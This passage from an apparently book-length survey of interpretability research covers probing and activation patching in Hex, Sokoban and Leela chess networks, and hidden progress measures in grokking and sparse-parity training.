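Lovering and colleagues then compared play with the probes. They dated improvement in each measure from the first checkpoint at which it had risen 5% above its starting value. By this standard, play improved before probe accuracy did, and both levelled off near the end of training. The two ladder concepts were exceptions. Probes detected them easily and with low selectivity, perhaps because ladders lie along the edges and so appear in fewer arrangements. The researchers infer that the concepts arise first in the search, and that the network learns them as its policy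 is trained to imitate the search.

The correct reply in the bridge test ends the game, so search can find it by trying moves, even if the network has no representation of bridges. Testing whether knowledge inside the network comes before skill therefore requires comparing the probe's results with the policy's play without search.

The published comparison gives one date for when each group of concepts appeared in play, but does not state whether that play came from search or the bare policy. The accompanying text attributes the dates to search. If so, the results do not show whether the probes improved before or after the bare policy. The probes could well have improved after the complete agent's play, which uses search, but before the bare policy's.

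The search also depends on the network. If the tests used the same 64 simulations per move as the games against MoHex, the search could not have tried all 65 replies in the simplest bridge position even once. It chooses which moves to try partly from the policy's probabilities. An untrained policy gives it little guidance, which may be why the agent with search also needed half the training run to start improving. If so, the claim that search discovers the concepts is only partly right, because search succeeds once the network has begun to favour the right moves.

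Another of their measurements supports this reading. Before the pass rates rose, the correct move was already gaining on the alternatives. Lovering and colleagues measured this with a z-score,

z = (x − x̄) / s

where x is the score of the correct move, x̄ is the average score over all moves and s is their standard deviation. They counted how often z exceeded 1, and this proportion rose earlier than the pass rate. They describe the agent as having "pre-conceptual" information that turns into a usable grasp of the bridge about 60% of the way through training.

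A z-score above 1 is much easier to reach than a pass. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 10 of 65 moves would exceed it, and the correct move would be among them on about 16% of boards by chance alone. One would therefore expect an early rise from a single quantity growing steadily. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains that when a test reports success only above a threshold, its result can jump even though the network's score improves smoothly. In its example, the probability of the correct answer rises from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test item, but accuracy stays at zero because one wrong answer remains slightly more probable. The bare policy could likewise improve on the bridge tests without passing any of them.

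### How the threshold can reverse the order

The choice of a 5% improvement also affects which measure appears to lead. The following invented numbers give the gain over the starting value, in percentage points, at four successive checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Gain in pass rate | Gain in probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 12 |
| 3 | 9 | 30 |
| 4 | 60 | 45 |

With a threshold of 5 points, the pass rate improves at checkpoint 1 and the probe at checkpoint 2, so the skill appears first in play. With a threshold of 10 points on the same data, the probe still improves at checkpoint 2 but the pass rate improves only at checkpoint 4, so the concept appears in the network two checkpoints before the skill appears in play.

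A low threshold marks the first small gain, while a high one marks when most of the learning happens. In this example, the agent's play barely changes for three checkpoints while the probe steadily gets better, so anyone looking at the whole curves would probably say that the probe improves first. The curves of Lovering and colleagues may look nothing like this, but we can't rule it out from a date for the first 5%.

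Equal thresholds also make play appear to improve first, because the two scores have different ranges. A pass rate can rise from almost 0% to 100%, but a probe for a balanced yes-or-no concept starts at 50%, or higher if the raw board already reveals part of the answer. In another invented case, probe accuracy rises linearly from 70% to 100% over 20 checkpoints, while the pass rate rises linearly from 0% to 100%. Both complete the same fraction of their rise at each checkpoint, yet the pass rate has gained 5 points by checkpoint 1 and the probe only by checkpoint 4. If 5% means a proportion of the starting value, the imbalance is worse, since a pass rate of 2% would need to reach only 2.1%.

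Dating each curve by when it reaches half of its total gain removes the effect of their different ranges. In the straight-line case, both curves reach that point at checkpoint 10. In the table, the probe reaches it at checkpoint 3 and the pass rate at checkpoint 4. The halfway point is still a choice, but it does not depend on how high each measure started.

Checkpoint spacing limits the precision of every such comparison. If the probe first passes its threshold at checkpoint 10 and the policy first passes its own at checkpoint 11, the probe's lead could be anywhere from almost nothing to almost two intervals. With 20 evenly spaced checkpoints, two intervals are a tenth of the training run. If both pass at checkpoint 10, the order is unknown. Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by saving more checkpoints around the period when the scores change, if they plan for this before training or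 can rerun the training.

The error bars in the Hex comparison don't show how stable the order is. They combine differences between random seeds with differences between short-term and long-term patterns, and all the checkpoints of the main agent come from one training run. Lovering and colleagues repeated their analyses on three other agents of different depths and widths, which makes it somewhat less likely that the results are peculiar to one network. They acknowledge that they did not test whether a mistake in recognising a pattern on a particular board leads to a mistake in playing it.

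### Hidden progress before a jump in accuracy

In much smaller networks without search, researchers have measured internal progress long before accuracy improved, so the Hex results do not show that a network's knowledge always lags behind its behaviour.

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained networks to solve sparse parity problems. The input is a list of n numbers, each +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of k of them, but the network isn't told which k. A rule that uses only some of the k numbers is right half the time, the same as guessing. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets. Most of the networks stayed near chance for a long time and then improved very quickly.

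Barak and colleagues show that training steadily strengthens the relevant inputs, because on average the updates push the weights on those inputs slightly harder than the rest. If training searched at random for the right set of inputs, success would be most likely in the first steps, and a few lucky runs would finish early. The researchers found no such runs in a million trials.

A simplified network that they analysed makes the mechanism visible. It divides the inputs into three groups, each containing one relevant input, computes a weighted sum for each group and multiplies the three sums. All weights start at 1. On average, training leaves the weights on irrelevant inputs unchanged, while each relevant weight w grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two, so that

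dw/dt = w², which gives w = 1/(1 − t).

For groups of 101 inputs, one can work out the accuracy from w:

| Training time t | Relevant weight w | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50.2% |
| 0.9 | 10 | about 66% |
| 0.98 | 50 | almost 100% |

At t = 0.5 the relevant weights have doubled, but accuracy has barely changed, because in each group one input of weight 2 is still outweighed by 100 irrelevant ones. In ordinary networks, Barak and colleagues tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. It grew throughout the long plateau, and it changed differently in a network trained on noise.

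Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a similar delay called grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but gets new ones right only much later. They trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, using 30% of all possible pairs. It soon answered these perfectly, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until around 10,000 passes through the data, then rose to nearly 100%.

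By examining the finished network, Nanda and colleagues worked out how it adds. It places the numbers on circles and turns addition into rotation. For inputs a and b, its score for each possible answer c is approximately

Σ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

summed over five values of k, called key frequencies, where αₖ is the weight of each. The cosines all equal 1 when c is the correct answer. For a = 100 and b = 20, the sum is 120 and the answer is 7. The difference of 113 is then a whole number of turns on every circle.

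They used this knowledge to build two measures of progress. Restricted loss is the network's error when they remove every frequency except the five key ones, and it falls as the adding mechanism becomes able to work alone. Excluded loss is the error when they remove only the key frequencies, and it rises as the network comes to depend more on the mechanism and less on memorised answers. Both measures changed continuously before accuracy jumped. The mechanism had formed before the jump, which came while a penalty on large weights was removing the memorised answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a related explanation of grokking, in which a memorising and a generalising mechanism compete and the penalty affects each differently.

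### Why these measures are not ordinary probes

For modular addition, the researchers knew what to measure only because they had reverse-engineered the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers typically derive a progress measure from the mechanism at the end of training and then apply it to earlier checkpoints. At 5,000 passes, nobody would have known which five frequencies to isolate, so researchers could use the measure to explain the jump afterwards but not to predict it in that first run. A probe needs only a labelled concept, so researchers can apply it to each checkpoint as soon as it is saved.

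The measures for modular addition, restricted and excluded loss, also track something the network uses, which a probe does not establish. Removing the key frequencies from the trained network reduces its performance to chance, and removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improves it.

Barak and colleagues' measure for parity did not require a finished network because they derived it from a theory of the task, in which a growing weight change reflects growing attention to the relevant inputs. In a Hex or chess network, the weights change for many reasons, so the same measurement would not show which skill was forming. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) could apply restricted and excluded loss to a new task because the rule, a checkerboard pattern on a 48 × 48 grid, was known in advance, but no comparable formula exists for defending a king.

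In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence for ordinary probing. At each checkpoint, they trained a new linear probe on the activations that feed the network's last linear layer, called the readout. They used the same training examples as for the network and compared the probe's accuracy with the network's. If the probe does better, the activations support better answers than the network gives. The method requires no knowledge of the mechanism.

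They applied this and other measures to modular addition, sparse parity and the composition of permutations. Before accuracy jumped, the activations were gradually improving, but the readout had adapted to the training examples faster than useful features could form. An internal measure can therefore improve before behaviour does, because the last step of the computation improves later.

However, a gap between probe and network does not always mean that a skill is developing. In a well-known case of apparent grokking on images of handwritten digits, Chou and colleagues found that an unusual training set-up had first damaged the activations and misaligned the readout. The later rise in accuracy was an artefact of this.

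It is uncertain how far these results carry over to game-playing agents. Grokking depends on a fixed set of examples that the network can memorise, while self-play keeps supplying new positions. The plateau in sparse parity is more relevant, since it occurs even when every example is new. But parity gives no reward for partial knowledge, whereas in Hex a policy that ranks the right reply fifth instead of twentieth already helps the search. Chou and colleagues also probed for the network's final answer, while the Hex probes are used to detect patterns that contribute to it. The nearest equivalent in Hex would be to train a new policy readout on each checkpoint's activations and run the bridge tests on it.

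### Concepts that become harder to read

Dating a concept by the first checkpoint where a probe can decode it assumes that the concept stays decodable. But Stockfish's material score becomes less decodable in AlphaZero's later layers, and other networks show the same decline.

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, trained transformers to predict the moves of agents that had to visit coloured cells on a grid in a certain order. The data did not include that order, but a linear probe could still decode which goal an agent was pursuing. The probe's accuracy jumped from 30% to about 50% roughly midway through the layers. But near the output, probes did worse on networks trained for more than 100,000 steps than on earlier versions.

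The networks could still be steered toward individual goals. Kobayashi and colleagues also trained small controllers, one per goal, which made the network pursue that goal by altering the activations in its middle layers. By switching the controllers on in order, they could get the network to complete longer tasks than any in its training data. Longer training generally made this work better. Probing only the last layer would therefore have shown a decline in the probe's score while the goals were becoming easier to control from the middle of the network. Because these networks learned by imitation, the results don't establish how often this happens under reinforcement learning.

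Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, offer a theory of how such a decline can arise. They consider a network that sees squares and circles, each either red or blue. Let u₁ be the average activations for red squares minus those for red circles, and u₂ the same difference for blue shapes. The two directions agree to the extent that

α = (u₁ · u₂) / (‖u₁‖‖u₂‖)

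is close to 1. In Hex, shape could stand for whether a bridge is present and colour for whether it is connected to the edges.

The value of α determines how well a probe fitted to one colour works on the other. Its error there is approximately Φ(−αd), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and d is half the distance between the blue averages, divided by the spread of the blue activations along the probe's direction. With d = 2, the error is about 2% for α = 1, 16% for α = 0.5 and 50% for α = 0. If a study fits its probes to one kind of position and tests them on another, its results therefore partly depend on α.

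For a simple linear network, Yang and colleagues solved the whole course of α during training. Its final value is

α = (1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y))

where νₓ and ν_y measure how strongly the inputs and the targets depend on particular combinations of shape and colour, relative to shape alone. If both equal 0.5, α ends at one third. If either is zero, it ends at 1. When the product of the two is below 1 and α starts below its final value, α first rises above that value and then falls back. A probe can therefore transfer less well late in training than it did earlier, even though the network's error on its own task keeps falling.

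The smaller the starting weights, the closer α comes to 1 at its peak and the longer it stays there, so a training run of fixed length may end before α starts to decline. The exact solution assumes that the readout is always optimal for the current activations, which real training does not guarantee. Small image networks still matched some of the theory's predictions. Smaller starting weights gave a higher peak, and deeper networks ended with a higher α.

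## Plans decoded from a Sokoban agent

The probes of AlphaZero, the Capture the Flag agents and the Hex agent do not show whether the agents use what the probes found. Testing this requires intervening on the activations. Bush, Chung and colleagues did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* with an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. They decoded what appeared to be the agent's plan, altered it and observed whether the agent followed the altered version. They also used training checkpoints to study when such plans appear.

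### The puzzle and the agent

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Each level in this study is an 8 × 8 grid with four boxes and four targets. The agent receives a reward of 1 for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level. It loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step.

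Unlike AlphaZero, the Sokoban agent has neither the rules of its game nor a search procedure built in. Its design, called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), comes from *An investigation of model-free planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019), which investigated whether ordinary reinforcement learning could produce planning in a general-purpose network. The DRC consists of recurrent layers whose state has the same layout as the board, with a set of numbers for each square. The network updates each square's numbers using the neighbouring squares and a summary of the whole grid. It runs several rounds of these updates, called ticks, before each move.

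Guez and colleagues found that DRC agents solved more levels when they had to stand still for a few steps at the start. These "thinking steps" leave the board unchanged but let the network run for more ticks. The agents could also solve levels with more boxes than they had seen in training. Guez and colleagues concluded that the agents plan, but a set of complicated rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour.

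Bush and colleagues trained a DRC agent with three layers and three ticks per move for 250 million transitions (single steps of the game). It then solved 97.3% of new levels of the kind it had trained on.

### Labels taken from the agent's future

The researchers guessed that a planning agent would track, for each square, the direction from which it will next enter the square and the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Each concept has five possible labels: up, down, left, right and never.

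These labels depend on what the agent does later in the episode, unlike a label for whether a queen is threatened, which depends only on the current board. Bush and colleagues could therefore assign them only after recording a whole episode. The same board may get different labels if two agents play it differently.

A separate probe for each layer and concept read the 32 numbers that the layer's memory holds for one square. With five labels, that makes 160 weights. A larger version read a 3 × 3 patch of squares. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 episodes, tested them on 1,000 others and fitted baseline probes to the raw observation. They used macro F1 because the agent never returns to most squares. Averaging the scores that they published for the five labels gives these values:

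| Concept and probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent direction, one square | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent direction, 3 × 3 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box direction, one square | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box direction, 3 × 3 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The one-square baseline is a weak control because it receives only the contents of that square, such as a wall or a box, while the agent's activations for the same square draw on the whole board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares doubled the baseline's score but helped the probes on the agent's activations much less. Larger patches, up to 7 × 7, showed the same pattern. The agent therefore seems to store what it will do at a square in the activations for that square.

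To test whether the agent stores a timed list of moves, the researchers also trained probes on entire layers to predict its action one to ten steps ahead. These probes had 64 times as many weights as the one-square probes but only slightly outperformed their baseline. The decoded plan therefore describes routes more than the timing of moves.

As with OpenAI Five, accurate predictions need not come from a plan. If a level has only one sensible solution, its layout largely determines what a competent agent will do, so a probe could be accurate if the network merely represented the layout in a form the probe could use. To test whether the decoded routes depended on upcoming moves, Bush and colleagues gave the network boards with no agent on them. The probes still decoded routes from boxes to targets, although no moves could follow. In some of these levels the routes later vanished, which they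 could not explain.

### A plan that changes before the agent acts on it

In one level that the researchers built by hand, the shortest route for the upper-left box runs down through a narrow corridor to a target in the middle. After the first tick, the decoded plan followed this route. But the box would block the corridor, so the agent could not get to the left of the box to push it right or reach another box and target at the lower left. Over the next few ticks, still within the first two steps of the episode, the plan changed to a longer route that avoids the corridor.

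In other levels, the decoded plan first sent two boxes to the same target and then redirected one of them. Bush and colleagues interpret such changes as the agent evaluating its plans. They also saw several routes grow at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and compare this to bidirectional search. These are selected examples, and they show that the plan changed, but not that the network had predicted the consequences of the first plan and judged them worse.

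Averages over many episodes are firmer evidence that plans improve with computation. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, macro F1 rose over the 15 additional ticks. They also built levels where the obvious first push would block a corridor that had another box and target at its far end. To solve at least half of these levels, the agent needed no thinking steps when the corridor was two squares long and three when it was 14 squares long. This is expected if the plan has to extend back along the corridor before it can influence the first push.

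### Rewriting the plan

To change the plan at a square, the researchers added the probe's weights for the desired label, w, to that square's activations, g:

g′ = g + w

This raises the probe's score for that label. If the agent uses what the probe reads, it should then act as though the label were true.

Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent can reach the boxes by a short or long path, and 200 in which it can push a box to a target by a short or long route. Without intervention, the agent takes the shorter way. At every step, they added the weights for "never" to the squares on the shorter way. They also added the weights for the appropriate direction to the first square of the longer way, until the agent entered that square or pushed the box off it. They counted a success only when the agent solved the level by the longer way. As a control, they repeated the procedure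 with random weights of similar overall size.

| What the researchers altered | Weights added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's path | From the probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The agent's path | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| The box's route | From the probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| The box's route | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random weights succeeded surprisingly often. For the agent's path at layer 3, five sets of random weights had an average success rate of 27.8%, with a standard deviation of 37.9 points. For the spread to be that large, at least one set must have succeeded in more than two thirds of the levels. Each level offers two ways to the goal, so almost any change that steers the agent away from one may send it along the other. The clearest evidence that the agent uses the decoded plans therefore comes from the box's route at layer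 3, where random weights hardly ever worked.

Another experiment makes it less likely that the interventions merely disrupted the agent. The researchers used 200 levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor, and the agent solved none of them without thinking steps. When they added the weights for entering the corridor, or for pushing the box out of the way, the agent solved levels it would otherwise have failed. Success depended on the layer. At layer 2, altering the agent's path worked very well, but altering the box's route worked no better than random weights.

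A concept can be easiest to decode at one layer while interventions on it work best at another. Box directions were most decodable at layer 2, but interventions on them worked best at layer 3. Bush and colleagues also trained an agent with nine layers and one tick per move, in which box directions were slightly easier to decode at layer 8 than at layer 6, but interventions were much more successful at layer 6. The researchers suggest that several layers represent the plan but only one of them changes it.

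Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested interventions on hard levels from a standard collection instead of levels built for the purpose. Their agent also had three layers and three ticks, but they trained it for about two billion steps. They changed the activations h only as much as necessary to bring a label's score up to a chosen value α:

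h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²

where p is the probe's list of weights. If the score h·p is 10, α is 30 and ‖p‖² is 4, the formula adds 5p, which raises the score by exactly 20. They also set the scores of the other labels to zero.

When the planned direction of a box was altered, the agent followed the new direction in 49.3% of cases. It often did not follow changes that would have trapped the box. When Taufeeque and colleagues tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without trapping the box, the success rate rose to 82.5%. Altering the agent's own direction worked in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% by the more generous count.

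In Bush and colleagues' study, by contrast, the agent's path was easier to alter than the box's route. Differences in method could explain this. Taufeeque and colleagues labelled squares by the direction in which the agent leaves them, not the direction from which it enters. They also altered only the current square, while Bush and colleagues marked the entire short path as "never" in levels that offered another path. Without that marking, the success rate for the agent's path fell sharply. In a hard level, the plan for the boxes also largely determines where the agent must walk, so changing only the agent's path may have little effect.

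### Planning with or without search

Both teams conclude that the agent has a plan and uses it, but they disagree about whether it searches for one. Bush and colleagues say an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They believe the Sokoban agent meets all three conditions.

Taufeeque and colleagues separate a plan, which is a sequence of future actions, from search, which generates several possible plans, evaluates their outcomes and selects the best. They found strong evidence of a plan, as the probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. But they could not find where the network stores the values of competing plans. The number of thinking steps needed for a level also did not correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. They conclude, with low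 confidence, that the agent does not search in this sense, but acknowledge that it may search using different rules of thumb.

Much of this disagreement is about the definition of evaluation. A network could produce all the changes in the decoded routes by repeatedly repairing a single plan, which some definitions would count as evaluation and others would not. Whether the network compares alternatives before it chooses is a factual question, but the decoded examples don't show whether it does. The agent's corrections are also not always reliable. Taufeeque and colleagues found a level in which their agent keeps trying to put two boxes onto the same target.

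*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) identifies "path channels", components of the network's state that store future moves. Connections between these channels extend plans from boxes and targets, which supports the account of routes growing from both ends. The connections also encode part of a model of how moves change the board, so an agent can learn part of such a model without having one built in.

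### Plans and thinking time during training

Bush and colleagues saved a checkpoint every million transitions for the first 50 million, a fifth of the training run. For each checkpoint, they trained new one-square probes on 1,000 episodes of its own play and tested them on another 500. They also measured how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels the checkpoint could solve when given five thinking steps.

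Most of the rise in macro F1 happened within these 50 million transitions, although the scores were still somewhat below the finished agent's. The agent also learned early to improve its plans by thinking, measured as the gain in macro F1 from the first to the fifteenth tick. Thinking steps helped checkpoints with higher macro F1 solve more additional levels, and the correlation was strong at all three layers. The researchers conclude that the agent benefits reliably from extra thinking only once it represents the two concepts well enough.

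The study does not establish whether plans develop before the gain in solved levels, although the preceding conclusion could suggest that they do. It plots the probe scores and the improvement of plans over training time, but it plots the gain in solved levels only against these measures, with one point per checkpoint, so the plots do not show when the gain began. The correlation does not establish the order either, because any two measures that rise during training will be correlated across checkpoints.

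The start of the gain would be hard to date in any case, because the gain is a small difference between two success rates. Suppose that, out of 1,000 levels, a checkpoint solves 60 only with thinking steps and 40 only without them. The net gain is 20 levels, with a standard error of about 10. An appendix describes the measure as the number of levels solved only with thinking steps. If the researchers did not subtract the losses, this checkpoint would appear to gain 60 levels, and even a checkpoint with no net benefit would appear to gain some.

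Probes can also decode plans from an agent that gains very little from thinking steps. Bush and colleagues trained a smaller agent, with one layer and nine ticks per move, for 100 million transitions. Probes could decode both concepts, and the agent's plans improved during thinking steps, but these steps let it solve only 0.8% more of the medium-difficulty levels. An agent of this size may be unable to solve many harder levels however long it thinks, so a small gain does not show that it fails to plan.

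The longer training run by Taufeeque and colleagues shows another problem with measuring skill by the gain from thinking. Most of the gain developed within the first 70 million steps, and it grew slightly until 200 million. It then plateaued on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones. Yet the agent kept improving, solving 47.9% of medium levels after 100 million steps and 76.6% after two billion. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that it was learning to decide for itself when to take time to think.

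The trained agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, usually within the first five steps of a level, which gives it extra ticks. On hard levels, the probe's F1 was 51% at the start of such circles, compared with 68% at matching steps elsewhere, and it then rose about 60% faster per step than usual. Forcing the agent to take six thinking steps eliminated about three quarters of the early circles. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, and these agents replaced much of their circling with waiting. The agent thus shows skill in taking extra time when its plan is poor, but a probe for whether it was circling reached an F1 of only 31%, compared with 13% for a probe that always outputs "yes".

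Taking labels from the agent's future behavior also limits what the checkpoint analysis can show about early detection. Macro F1 can rise just because the agent wanders less and becomes more predictable, as may have happened with OpenAI Five. And if an early checkpoint encoded the correct route for a box but pushed the box elsewhere, the correct route would count as an error. The probe can therefore predict moves within an episode, but its score cannot show that the network encodes a solution the agent does not yet play.

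Labels based on an optimal solution would avoid this problem, at least in levels with only one such solution. Taufeeque and colleagues computed optimal solutions with A* for levels in the collection that both teams used. Researchers could train probes on labels from those solutions to test whether a checkpoint encodes the right route before the agent can follow it.

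## Chess solutions that Leela computes but does not play

In some chess puzzles, the middle layers of Leela's network rank the winning move first, but the last layer ranks another move higher. This is the clearest case so far of a game-playing network containing knowledge that doesn't show in its play. The evidence comes from comparing layers of one trained network, not checkpoints from its training, so it can't show whether knowledge comes before skill during training.

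The finding builds on evidence that the network represents moves beyond the one it has to choose. McGrath and colleagues inferred from a checkmate probe that AlphaZero's network looks one move ahead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues searched Leela for look-ahead of more than one move and tested whether the network uses it.

### Leela's network

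Jenner and colleagues studied Leela's policy without its usual tree search. A bot that plays this way with a slightly smaller network has reached ratings above 2600 on Lichess, an online chess site. That is below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

The network is a transformer with 15 layers, and it keeps a separate list of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares. In each layer, 24 attention heads first move information between squares. Each head computes 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, one for every pair of squares, and each weight sets how much one square receives from the other. Then the feed-forward part of the layer processes each square's numbers separately. After the last layer, the policy head scores each move using the numbers for the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on.

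The policy head ties each move to its squares, so Jenner and colleagues guessed that the middle layers might store information about a future move on the square where the piece will land.

### Later moves and their squares

Jenner and colleagues needed positions that are hard to solve without looking ahead. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a recorded best line. They discarded those that a much smaller network could solve, then kept only those that Leela solved and in which the opponent's reply was fairly obvious. About 22,500 puzzles remained. In one of them, White puts a knight on g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. They count each player's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third.

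Their main method, activation patching, begins with a small change to the position, such as removing a pawn, that makes the winning move bad. They chose changes that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the small network's, to avoid changes that matter for obvious reasons. They ran Leela on both positions, then reran it on the original with the numbers for one square at one layer replaced by those from the altered position. If this makes the winning move less probable, Leela's choice depended on the information on that square.

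They measured the effect in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the winning move. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle among the other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, averaged only 0.55, which would take 50% down to 37%. In the example, the network has to choose only the knight move to g6, but its choice depends on what it has stored on h4.

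In later layers, the landing square of the first move matters most, so information must reach it from the landing square of the third. An attention head in layer 12, L12H12, appears to carry some of this information. Jenner and colleagues set to zero the one weight in this head that links the third move's landing square to the first's. In more than 10% of puzzles, this reduced the log odds by over 1.5 (a drop of 1.5 takes a probability from 50% to 18%). Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

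They also found heads whose weights follow the moves of a particular piece: 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move puts a rook on h4, for example, the rook heads could carry information about what it would attack from there to other squares. Blocking information from leaving the landing square through the heads for the matching piece lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles with longer lines. Blocking the heads for other pieces made little difference.

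Finally, they trained a probe to predict the landing square of the third move, t₃, given that of the first, t₁:

P(t₃ = y) ∝ exp(h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_t₁)

where h_y is the list of numbers for square y, and U and V are matrices fitted to the data. The probe compares two squares in the same way as an attention head does. It was 92% accurate after layer 12, against 15% on a network with random parameters. The selection of puzzles helps to explain the high figure, because the third move is predictable only if Leela has found the line and the opponent has one clear reply.

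In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The evidence is weaker for the rest, where most effects were smaller and the single link in L12H12 mattered less than the head's other weights combined. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position, and they did not test whether it compares different lines.

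### How far the look-ahead reaches

Cruz extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth, counting the one the network has to choose now. In most types of five-move puzzle, patching the fifth move's landing square affected the network's choice of first move. Probe accuracy fell with distance and was low for the seventh move, though still better than on a random network, so seven moves seems close to the limit of how far ahead the network looks.

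The mechanism also depends on the type of position. Head L12H12 matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. It also matters more in lines that end in checkmate than in other lines. Another head in the same layer, L12H17, is more active in lines without checkmate.

Cruz also examined 609 puzzles with two good lines, where Leela gave each line's first move a probability of about one half. Patching the landing square of the third move in one line often made the first move of the other line more probable, so the later moves of both lines seem to influence the choice. Cruz acknowledges that this could be either true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. In either case, the network stores and uses information about later moves.

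### What each layer would play

Sandmann and colleagues asked what move Leela would choose if it stopped at an earlier layer. They used the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced for language models in 2020. It passes a middle layer's activations straight through the network's output head. This can work because each layer adds its results to a running list of numbers, so the format stays similar from layer to layer. Leela also rescales the list after each addition, so they set the contributions of all later layers to zero but kept the rescaling, then applied the policy head.

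A middle layer's numbers may not yet be in a form that the policy head can decode correctly. A translator could be trained to convert them, but it would learn to reproduce the network's final output and so tend to erase the disagreements that Sandmann and colleagues wanted to study. Instead, they checked whether the readings made sense as chess by having the layers play one another. The readings produced real, though weak, play. With the layers numbered from 0 to 14, the Elo rating rose from 609 at layer 0 to 1,082 at layer 10, 1,356 at layer 12 and 1,670 at layer 13. The full network reached 2,268.

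In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first at some middle layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. They collected 8,648 of them from Lichess, using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues. They also required the full network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% after the earlier moves were played. With the same filters for difficulty, the network solved 23,601 puzzles. The logit lens also showed forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks.

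### A rook sacrifice

In one forgotten puzzle, White's rook on g3 stands between White's queen on f2 and Black's queen on h4. White wins by capturing on g7 with the rook, giving check. Black has to answer the check and takes the rook, and White's queen then captures Black's. The table gives the probabilities of White's capture on g7 and two alternatives at several layers.

| Layer | Rook takes g7 | Queen takes a7 | King to f1 |
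|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.0% | 27.2% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 35.0% | 52.4% | 0.3% |
| 6 | 64.6% | 29.9% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 82.7% | 14.9% | 0.3% |
| 12 | 80.7% | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| 13 | 50.8% | 2.2% | 30.4% |
| 14 (output) | 31.6% | 0.3% | 53.0% |

The network ends up preferring a quiet king move that loses. Its value head, which estimates the chances of a win, draw and loss, gives White a 99.5% chance of winning when given the position after the rook capture, and a 91.1% chance of losing when given the position after the king move.

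The table also shows why a correct move in a middle layer is weak evidence by itself. The rook capture already has the highest probability at layer 0, long before the layers where Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead. The next most likely move there is also a capture, and the early layers generally favour captures, so the first layer was probably right for a reason unrelated to winning the queen. Something different may happen around layers 10 to 12, but these probabilities can't show it.

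### Safe moves instead of sacrifices

The forgotten solutions are mostly forcing moves, with 76.9% giving check and 77.9% making a capture (many do both). In 68.3% of the puzzles, the network plays a quiet move instead. The winning line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of all the forgotten puzzles, partly because of the filters, which also favour sacrifices among solved puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, which allows a fairer comparison, 57% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones.

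Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe play. To measure this, they calculated how each layer's preferred moves would change a concept such as king safety:

Δc = Σ π(m) [c(position after m) − c(current position)]

where π(m) is the layer's probability for move m, and c is one of Stockfish 8's evaluation terms. The early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. Later layers increasingly favoured moves that protect their own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

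They then steered the network against this tendency by altering its activations h, as Bush and colleagues had done with the Sokoban agent's plans:

h′ = h + α n g / ‖g‖

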